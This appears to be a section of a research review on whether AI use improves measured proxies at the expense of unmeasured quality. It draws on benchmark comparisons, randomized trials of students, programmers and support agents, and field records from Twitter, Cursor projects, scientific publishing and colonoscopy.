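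Other evidence partly supports their view. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on real tasks set by its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set.

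In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated time horizons from the models' general benchmark scores, with success defined as completing 80% of tasks. These estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the estimates implied. But it did grow, so the comparison does not show that unmeasured ability fell or stood still. Internal work may also be harder for reasons unrelated to scoring, for instance because it depends on knowledge only the company's staff have.

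METR and Kapoor and colleagues could both be right. Suppose that over a year the share of a model's work that passes automatic tests rises from 40% to 80%, and the share that experts accept rises from 20% to 50%. The gap between the two widens from 20 to 30 percentage points, but experts also accept more of the work that passes, five eighths of it instead of half. One side could cite the wider gap and the other the higher acceptance rate, without disagreeing about the data.

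Researchers could investigate this by giving each new generation of models the same private tasks and grading every result twice, once with automatic tests and once with experts who don't know who produced it. METR's study of maintainers came close to this for small code changes, but it was too small to measure the trend. By a standard calculation, it would have needed about two and a half times as many reviews for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 9.6 points a year. It also covered only five models, which are too few to represent a trend.

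The experts should also review human work, from people who had the same chances to revise as the models. Besides accepting or rejecting each piece, they should estimate how long it would take to fix. Otherwise a model whose work is almost acceptable gets the same result as one whose work is far from acceptable, and years of progress could go unnoticed. Every round should include some work the experts have already judged, because their standards may change. METR expects that maintainers' standards could change as they review more AI-written code.

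If experts' grades rose much more slowly than test results on the same tasks, Kapoor and colleagues would have a strong case. If the grades started lower but rose about as fast, METR's picture of broad improvement would be closer to the truth, and models would mostly just be improving later at open-ended work. Only flat or falling grades alongside rising test results would suggest that measured performance was improving at the expense of what the tests don't measure, and researchers would still have to establish the cause.

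Expert reviews are slow and expensive, so researchers may want to use AI judges instead. METR suggested in 2025 that if such judges worked well on messier tasks, developers could use them to train models in the qualities that tests miss. But *Why machines will still not rule the world* cites studies in which AI judges favoured longer answers, and in which citations and formatting influenced their judgements whether or not the answer was correct. A study that used AI judges in place of experts would be comparing benchmark scores with another proxy for quality.

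## Randomised trials of people working and learning with AI

Expert reviews can reveal a gap between a score and the quality of the work, but they seldom show what caused it. Randomised trials can show the cause, because if chance decides who gets an AI tool, the people with and without it should be alike on average in every other way, so any large difference between them is probably due to the tool. The trials relevant to displacement measure both what people produce with the AI and something that this output doesn't show, such as what they can do later without it.

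### Practice marks and unaided exams

Teachers set practice problems to help students learn, and the marks are a proxy for learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested how a chatbot affects both. Nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey took part in sessions covering about 15% of their maths curriculum. In each session, they first worked on practice problems with their notes and textbook. Some students, chosen at random, also had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others had GPT Tutor, which the researchers built on the same model with advice from teachers. GPT Tutor gave hints rather than direct answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where three of the researchers worked. Everyone then took an exam with no help.

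Compared with students who had no chatbot, students who used GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower in the exam. Students who used GPT Tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam. Bastani and colleagues report that students often asked GPT Base for solutions and copied them, and did not notice that they were learning less.

A school that chose between the two chatbots by practice marks would have picked GPT Tutor, which was harmless, but would have wrongly concluded that GPT Tutor taught students more than their notes and textbook did. GPT Base meets three of the four conditions for displacement, because the proxy (practice marks) rose, learning fell, and random assignment shows that the chatbot caused both changes. The fourth condition is doubtful because nobody at the school was choosing tools by practice marks, although students who copied solutions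 were arguably pursuing higher marks.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar pattern after sessions of only 10 to 15 minutes. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments. Participants worked through a series of problems, and some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions to the fraction problems, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the answer. They then removed the AI without warning, and everyone faced the same three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

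| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: no AI | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could reach three by asking it for the answers. This removed people who were bad at fractions from the comparison group but kept them in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone before introducing the AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

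In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. People who said they had not used the AI at all solved 89%, well above the 77% in the group that never had it. Having an AI and not using it can't have made them better at fractions, so they must have been more able or more motivated to begin with, although the groups had done about equally well on the easy screening problems. The gap between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints may also reflect such differences, so these results don't show that hints are harmless. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in an experiment with logic puzzles that people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, which may have the same explanation.

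The AI group may have practised less, or found it tedious to work alone after getting instant answers. Either is more plausible than losing the ability to add fractions in a quarter of an hour. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take. They tested people immediately, so we can't tell whether the effect lasted until the next day.

### AI tutors that improved learning

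Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the company's trial of its own Gemini model with 1,763 students in 48 maths classrooms in Sierra Leone. Half the classrooms in each school and grade, chosen at random, used the model's Guided Learning feature in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Teachers in both groups received the same training, and Google hired an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and run the tests. Scores in the Gemini classrooms were 0.26 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The margin of error runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

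Students who started ahead gained more than those who started behind. The benefit grew by about 0.2 for each standard deviation in a student's starting level. By that estimate, a student one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and a student equally far below gained about 0.06. A ministry that looked only at the average gain would not see that the students who most needed help got very little. Google acknowledges the problem and says it wants weaker students to gain more than stronger ones.

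The largest of these trials, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), covered 7,200 students, mostly in applied science and mathematics. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses. Some built coaches that answered questions with questions, and others built simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers randomly assigned classes to use the tools immediately or wait a term. They then compared each class's exam results with those of earlier years, using only exams that students took without AI.

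Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations relative to the classes that waited (margin of error 0.06 to 0.59). Students' recorded activity and their course evaluations did not detectably change, and both estimates were slightly negative. Universities routinely collect these two measures, and a dean who judged the tools by them would have seen no benefit and might have cancelled them. This is the opposite of the error critics expect, which is that the usual measures will fail to show a decline.

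Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu worked on both this trial and the Turkish one, so the opposite results don't simply reflect a divide between opposing groups of researchers. The results may differ because students used the AI differently. Most of the university instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer. In Sierra Leone, students sought direct answers in only 5% of conversations, and Gemini gave direct solutions in about 2% of its messages.

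This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Bastani and colleagues tested it most directly, by randomly assigning students to a chatbot with or without guardrails. The guardrails prevented harm but produced no gain. The gains in other studies may have come from the lessons teachers built around the AI, or from longer use. Li and colleagues had too few classes to tell which designs worked.

They credit the instructors' knowledge of their own students, but putting teachers in charge may not be enough. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a draft paper by Sungu and others, "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching", which reports an experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students at a chain of private schools in Turkey. Sungu suspects that teachers had AI generate homework and lesson plans with very little input of their own, so the materials were not good enough.

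*StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and tested them on material for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. In British schools, *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) found that students with an AI tutor outperformed those doing ordinary science revision by 0.33 standard deviations. This result is less certain because 31% of the students never took the final test, and more of them were from the group without the tutor.

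### Programmers learning a new tool

People also learn by doing their jobs, and a manager who counts finished tasks doesn't see how much they learned. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the whole solution. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible, paid them a flat fee and then quizzed them on Trio without AI.

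Anthropic, Tamkin's employer, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had little commercial reason to publicise this. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, perhaps because the programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. The group without AI also reported learning more, so unlike the Turkish students, the programmers in this trial had some sense that they learned less with AI.

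The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be chance. All 26 of them completed both tasks, however, whereas four of the 26 without AI ran out of time. The trade between speed and learning is clearer in the different ways people used the assistant:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
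| Relied on it more and more | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

A manager who measured only speed would prefer the four programmers who had the AI write everything. The seven who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer and scored nearly as well as people without AI. These groups are tiny, though, and the programmers chose their own methods, so the table has the same weakness as the comparison between answers and hints. Heavy reliance on AI also wasn't always fast. The people who repeatedly asked it to fix their code took the longest and scored the lowest.

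Whether a low quiz score matters depends on what programmers still need to know. If AI can write and repair all the code that uses Trio, someone who never learns Trio may have lost nothing of value. Shen and Tamkin argue that people need these skills to catch the AI's mistakes. GPT-4o was an old model when they published, and newer models make fewer mistakes, so their argument is probably weaker now for routine work. It remains strong where an undetected error would do serious harm. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports a similar trade-off with coding agents, which do more of the work themselves. The agents improved productivity but harmed understanding.

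### Measured speed and perceived speed

Earlier studies of programmers often measured productivity by counting lines of code or submitted changes. AI can raise these counts without more work getting done, because it may write longer code for the same job or lead people to split a job into more pieces. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a trial run by METR, avoided this problem. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each of 246 tasks, the researchers then randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI.

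The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. If a task would take 100 minutes without AI, that means they believed it took 80 minutes with AI, when it took 119. Among experts who had not taken part, economists predicted a time saving of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

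The slowdown result is now mostly out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Neither difference was statistically significant, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks for the same reason. One participant never finished any of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

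The first trial's finding that participants misjudged AI's effect on their speed may hold up better than the slowdown it measured. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much sounder lesson than the slowdown. But sixteen people are too few to establish how large the error usually is, and fewer than half of them had used the trial's main AI tool before. More experienced users might estimate the effect more accurately.

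Companies that ask their staff how much time AI saves are using estimates as a proxy for time saved, and in this trial such estimates were wrong even about the direction of the effect. METR (2026), which surveyed people on how much AI tools had increased their speed and the value of their work around March 2026, warns that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. A company that relies on such answers could therefore believe it was trading some quality for speed when it was getting no extra speed.

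Measured time can also mislead. Some developers in METR's second trial said their finished work differed when they used AI, for example in how much documentation or how many tests they wrote. A trial that records only hours would not capture these differences, whether they made the work better or worse.

### Code that someone else has to change

If AI helps programmers finish sooner by producing messier code, the next person to work on that code should find it harder to change. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echoes of AI* with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a recipe-finding web application, some with AI assistants and some without. In the second, 75 new developers each received one of the resulting versions at random and had to extend it without AI.

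The median time to finish the first phase was 31% lower for developers with AI. Other developers then extended the code, taking a median of 136 minutes when it came from the AI group and 173 minutes when it came from the other group. That difference could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that the AI group saved time by neglecting the code. The extended code averaged 8.49 out of 10 for quality where AI had helped with the original and 8.44 where it had not, and automated tests covered about 70% of the code in both cases.

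This is good evidence against displacement, because it measures what the critics say goes unmeasured. A developer who has to change unfamiliar code runs into its faults whether or not anyone measures them. Borg works for the company that makes the quality score, but the time the successors needed does not depend on that score. Borg and colleagues also cite a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank in which programmers with an AI assistant finished 42% faster and wrote code with fewer bugs.

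The trial can't rule out a moderate slowdown for successors. Its margin of error runs from 38 minutes slower with the AI group's code, about a fifth of the time the task took, to 90 minutes faster. It also had too few participants to reliably detect anything but a large difference. The trial randomised only who inherited which code. The researchers mostly gave AI to developers who liked using it, so the 31% saving may partly reflect differences between the developers. The AI group also had fewer advanced Java programmers, but that imbalance is unlikely to have hidden much harm, because if it had any effect, it should have made the group's code worse.

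A longer trial might find problems that this one missed, because extra code is often harmless at first and becomes a burden when a team must maintain it for years. Four developers with AI added more than 2,000 lines each. One of them added 10,788, though about 90% of those lines were comments, tests and a ready-made library. Nobody without AI added more than 660.

The maintainers in METR's study judged AI-written code more harshly, but they were reviewing changes that models had made on their own. Borg and colleagues ran their trial in late 2024, when developers mostly used AI for suggestions and chose what to keep. One participant described repeatedly pushing the AI towards better code, and said 30 years of experience had taught them when to do so. That supervision may have kept the code maintainable. If so, the result may not hold for companies that let agents work with little review.

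### Stories that resemble one another

Displacement can also happen across a group without making any one person's work worse. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had people write very short stories, some of them with ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas more highly, but those stories were more similar to each other.

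Ratings of single stories don't measure this similarity, just as ratings of single chatbot answers don't measure how alike the answers are. The writer has little reason to care, since her own story got better, but people who read many stories, such as the editor of an anthology, get less variety. The result is plausible because models also give similar answers on their own, though writers who used different models or rejected the first idea might converge less. An editor could also correct for the similarity by choosing stories that differ, which is easier than teaching people a skill they never learned.

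### From trials to workplaces

The longest of these trials followed students for about a term, and the shortest lasted about a quarter of an hour. All were too short to test the most serious version of the worry, which concerns whole careers. In an essay for the Australian public service, Schmidtchen cites the experiments by Liu and colleagues to argue that juniors need to struggle with hard tasks before they use AI. He warns that an organisation that skips this apprenticeship "will look productive on every metric" until it runs out of experts years later. That may be right, but a few minutes of work on fractions is very weak evidence for it. Hospital records of how well clinicians detect disease after working with AI come closer to testing it, though without random assignment.

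The researchers also chose the proxies themselves, and in most cases nobody's job depended on them. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee, Liu and colleagues paid the same for right and wrong answers, and METR paid by the hour. A company that gave bonuses for finished tasks would give workers more reason to let the AI do everything, so the loss of learning could be greater than in the trials. But bad code and poorly trained staff also harm the company, so it has a reason to prevent them that volunteers in a trial don't have. The trials therefore don't show whether real incentives would increase or reduce displacement.

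People who will work without AI are also getting harder to find. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, about a third of the programmers assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite explicit warnings. The researchers had to switch recruitment platforms and check screen recordings. Trials that compare two ways of using AI, as Bastani and colleagues did with their two chatbots, largely avoid this problem and are closer to the decision most schools and companies now face.

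## Records from AI systems in use

Unlike the systems in most of these trials, AI systems in everyday use rely on the deployer's own proxy, and their records can cover thousands of people over many months. But deployers rarely choose at random who gets an AI system, so researchers need another way to find a fair comparison.

In a staggered rollout, an organisation gives a tool to some people months before others. Researchers compare how the early group's results changed with how results changed over the same months for people still waiting, so anything that affected both groups equally, such as a busy season, cancels out. In a platform audit, researchers collect what a platform's algorithm shows each user and what a simpler rule would have shown the same user at the same moment. They compare the two sets by a standard that the algorithm does not optimise.

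### A feed ranked by engagement

In 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet, retweet it or linger on it for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited the algorithm that February for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They had 806 participants install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm picked for them. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each participant followed, mixed the two sets and asked the participant about every tweet.

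| What participants reported | Algorithm's picks compared with latest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards political opponents in the tweet | +0.24 |
| Their own anger after reading | +0.27 |
| Their own happiness after reading | +0.12 |
| Their opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

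The differences are in standard deviations, so a difference of 0.47 means that a typical tweet picked by the algorithm was angrier than roughly 68% of the latest tweets.

The political tweets meet all four conditions for displacement. Twitter ranked tweets by predicted engagement, and in its own experiments people had spent more time on the site with this ranking than with the latest tweets shown first. Participants wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the political tweets they would otherwise have seen. The ranking is the only plausible cause, because the audit compares each person's two feeds at the same moment.

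Across all tweets, however, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's picks. Engagement was therefore a usable proxy for what people wanted from Twitter in general, but a poor one for which political tweets they wanted. This failure is much milder than that of the toy recommender in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, which sacrificed every quality its proxy left out. It is also unclear how long the effect on readers lasted, because Milli and colleagues asked about feelings straight after each tweet. They cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant change in hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months.

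They also simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. From the roughly twenty tweets collected for each participant, they kept the ten that the participant most wanted to see. This feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But almost all the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed.

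What people say they want is also a proxy, and here it left out contact with people they disagree with. To correct for this, Milli and colleagues changed the ranking slightly, placing the less hostile of two tweets higher when a participant wanted both equally. This greatly reduced hostile content without filling the feed with posts from the reader's own side. A real platform might get different results because it chooses from far more than twenty tweets. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in a national survey (53% were under 35, compared with 33%) and more likely to be Democrats.

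### Customer support with an AI adviser

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a company that sells business software. The company introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, an early language model, mostly between autumn 2020 and the following winter. It suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Members of the same team got access in different months because only two people were available to train the agents and the company's budget for the tool was limited.

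The company had several proxies for good service, and it paid bonuses for meeting targets such as chats per hour. Managers estimated that the bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay.

| Measure | Average before AI | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Minutes per chat | 43 | −3.7 |
| Chats per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 points |
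| Net promoter score | 80 | −0.12 |

The net promoter score is the percentage of surveyed customers who would recommend the agent minus the percentage who would not. The last two changes are too small to matter much, so the agents did not become faster by solving fewer problems or annoying their customers.

The company was already tracking all five measures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues analysed the text of the chats to study qualities the company was not tracking. Customers were more polite to agents who had the assistant, and they asked to speak to a supervisor less often. Fewer of the newer agents quit, too. This case meets the first two conditions for displacement but, on average, not the third.

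This counts against a general claim that AI deployment improves what is measured at the expense of what is not. Speed was easy to count and a good part of people's pay depended on it, while patience with a frustrated customer takes time. If optimising a proxy reliably reduced such qualities, it should have done so here. Instead, the assistant seems to have made both parts of the job easier, and Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts no conflict in that case. The assistant's developers had also given extra weight to chats by the best agents and trained it to prefer replies that expressed empathy, so it was not trained for speed alone.

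The average includes a small loss among the best agents. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more issues per hour, but the most skilled fifth resolved no more per hour than before, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. They still followed the assistant's suggestions increasingly often, perhaps because accepting an adequate reply takes less effort than writing a better one. In a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, by contrast, the strongest fifth of agents followed only 18% of the AI's suggestions, while the weakest fifth followed 39% (*Generative AI in Action*, 2026).

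Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that when the assistant broke down, agents who had been using it still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. This improvement grew with months of use. It appeared only among agents who had followed the assistant's advice closely, which suggests that they had learned from it. Outages were rare, so these estimates are rough.

The company itself decided which problems counted as "resolved", and may have included some that came back a week later. The assistant also only advised the people answering customers, so the result is weak evidence about systems that answer customers themselves, as Klarna's chatbot did.

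### Software projects that adopted Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with an AI agent that can change many files at once. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tracked projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, until August 2025. It compared 806 projects whose files showed that someone had started using Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that did not adopt it.

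In the first month, the Cursor projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. That gain disappeared after two months, but two measures from SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely faults, showed lasting increases. Its warnings rose by 30%. Its complexity score, which estimates how hard code is to understand, rose by 42% in the main results, although the paper's discussion gives the figure as 25%.

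Much of the rise in warnings seems to have come from the amount of new code. When He and colleagues adjusted for project size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher. The agent therefore seems to have written somewhat more complicated code than people would have, and the projects also had much more code to maintain.

He et al. found that projects slowed down when their code became more complex, but this can't be the main reason the speed gain disappeared, because they estimate that complexity would have had to rise by around 300% to cancel it out. They think many developers were excited by Cursor at first, then became frustrated and stopped using it. Projects stayed faster in the months when people were still adjusting Cursor's settings, which fits that explanation.

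Probably nobody in these projects was optimising a proxy. He and colleagues chose lines of code as their measure of speed, and half the projects had three or fewer contributors, who are unlikely to have set each other targets for lines written. Their finding is better described as a maintenance burden. A company that rewards programmers for volume might create the same burden through displacement, but this study doesn't test that.

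The evidence that Cursor caused the burden is fairly good, because the two groups of projects had been developing in similar ways before adoption, and warnings and complexity rose more where Cursor users did most of the work. The evidence that the burden harmed anyone is weaker, because a program judged the code, and He and colleagues point out that complexity scores were designed for code written by people. In Borg and colleagues' trial, developers who inherited AI-assisted code were no slower. However, that application was small, and Cursor's agent could build whole features, not just make suggestions.

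He et al. cite an analysis of 567 changes made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which projects accepted 83.8%. This is compatible with their own findings, since a change can be acceptable when it is submitted and still make the project harder to maintain a year later. Agents have improved a great deal since these records end. Better agents write cleaner code, but people also let them write more of it, so the effect may now be smaller or larger than the records show.

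### More papers, narrower topics and polished prose

Scientists compete for jobs and grants partly on their papers and citations, so these numbers affect decisions even though no single deployer controls them. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) identified 310,957 papers that used AI methods, or 0.75% of the 41.3 million it searched from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations and began leading projects 1.37 years sooner.

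Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by placing each paper in an abstract space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and calculating how far batches of papers spread out. AI papers spread out 4.63% less than other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other. Hao and colleagues call this pattern "lonely crowds", in which many scientists work on the same popular problem without engaging with one another's work. The likely reason is that AI is most useful where data is plentiful, so its users gather there.

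Two proxies are high and a quality that neither measures is low, which looks like displacement. But the study compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole became narrower. If the AI papers are additional, the other 99% still cover everything they did before. The range would shrink only if AI drew scientists away from subjects with little data. The career rewards give them a reason to move, but the study doesn't track whether individual scientists changed subjects.

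Some of the career advantage may also be an artefact. In the career analysis, Hao and colleagues count scientists as AI users if they have published any paper that used AI, so those who publish more are more likely to qualify by chance. If one paper in a hundred used AI at random, a scientist with 30 papers would have a 26% chance of counting as a user, and one with three papers would have a 3% chance. The advantage persisted among scientists with similar early careers, but Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause.

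This harm is better described as crowding than as displacement. Each scientist chooses a sensible topic, but the choices overlap, much as the AI-assisted stories in Doshi and Hauser's experiment were better individually but more alike as a group. The individual papers may well be good. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research using AI tended to be more novel and more cited, though this depended heavily on how the researchers used it.

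Most of the AI in Hao and colleagues' data analysed measurements, and much of it predates chatbots. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied AI as a writing aid. They used the wording of abstracts from 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) to estimate when each author started using a language model. Authors who had started then produced 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the repository, than similar authors who had not.

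Reviewers and editors have long treated sophisticated writing as a rough sign of careful research. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no signs of AI help, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a machine learning conference.

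Polished prose has become a less reliable sign of good research. This fits Strathern's version of Goodhart's law, in which the measure gets worse, but it doesn't show that anyone's research got worse. No one had to game the measure for this to happen, because a scientist who only wants help with her English will get polished prose whether or not her results are any good. Reviewers now have to read more papers and can tell less from a quick look at each. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that reviewers will rely on an author's reputation instead, which would hurt newcomers.

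The old signal was also unfair, because it partly measured fluency in English. Output rose most among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, by 43% to 89%, probably because writing in English had taken them the most time. If their research was as good as other people's, the old signal undervalued it, and science has gained from the increase.

Kusumegi and colleagues, whose data end in June 2024, also found some evidence against narrowing. After authors started using language models, they were 12% more likely to cite books, and the work they cited was newer and slightly less famous. These findings don't contradict those of Hao and colleagues, since scientists can read more widely while choosing to study the same few problems, but they are a reason not to assume that every kind of AI narrows science. Neither group claims to have shown cause.

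### Endoscopists working without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop or die of bowel cancer later, so hospitals use the rate as a measure of quality. AI tools can raise the rate by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

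Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors got used to the tool. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 but continued to do some colonoscopies without it. In the three months before, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found them in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5.

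The result drew a lot of criticism, mostly about what else had changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, he also doubted that doctors with more than 27 years of experience could lose real skill in three months, and thought they might just have behaved differently when the AI was off.

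Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find and could have shown whether they were rushing. It is also unclear whether chance alone decided which of the later patients had no AI. The two groups of patients differed, but the later group had more men, who have adenomas more often. That should have raised the detection rate, which makes the result more striking. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas, which matter most, as before.

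A Norwegian trial has since tested whether using AI causes a lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

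| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with AI. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. But the margin of error includes a fall of about 5 points among the experienced doctors, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one.

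Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were using AI for some patients and not for others in the same weeks, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the patients most at risk are those whose doctor usually has AI but does not have it that day. A third study, which Pedersen and colleagues cite, followed doctors for three years and found that their unaided detection rates did not fall. An editorial on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this "a reassuring signal", though over three years doctors may improve for other reasons. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of such skill loss among clinicians only in the Polish study.

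Nothing suggests that the Polish centres gave up unaided skill to improve some other measure. If the fall was real, it is better described as a loss of skill or a change of habit. By contrast, the support agents in the American study got faster even when their assistant was down. They could read each suggestion and see how the customer reacted, whereas a doctor learns less about how to search from a box around a polyp.

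The detection rate with AI is a more likely example of a proxy improving without the outcome it stands for. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. But *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* explains that the improvement is clearest for tiny polyps, and that nobody yet knows whether finding them prevents deaths. Doctors using AI also removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, and removing these may not prevent cancer.

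American endoscopists now have a target of 35% for the detection rate. A hospital could buy AI and pass the target while doing little more to prevent cancer than before, because the rate came to be trusted when doctors raised it by looking carefully. The trials also found slightly more advanced growths with AI, 12.7% against 11.5%, so some of the benefit is probably real, but it will take years of follow-up to show how much.

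### Early adopters, other changes and missing records

People who get AI first are rarely typical. At the software company, agents who would later get the assistant were resolving 2.0 issues an hour before they had it, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted only for date and location, the assistant appeared to raise productivity by 24%. The estimate fell to 15% when they compared each agent with their own earlier record and allowed for growing experience. A company that compared only users with non-users would have overestimated the benefit.

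This kind of bias can also exaggerate harm. The Cursor projects were those where someone had saved the tool's settings with the code. If these projects used Cursor most heavily, the average project would have had less trouble than they did. But as He and colleagues point out, they may equally have been the most careful users, in which case the average project would have had more trouble.

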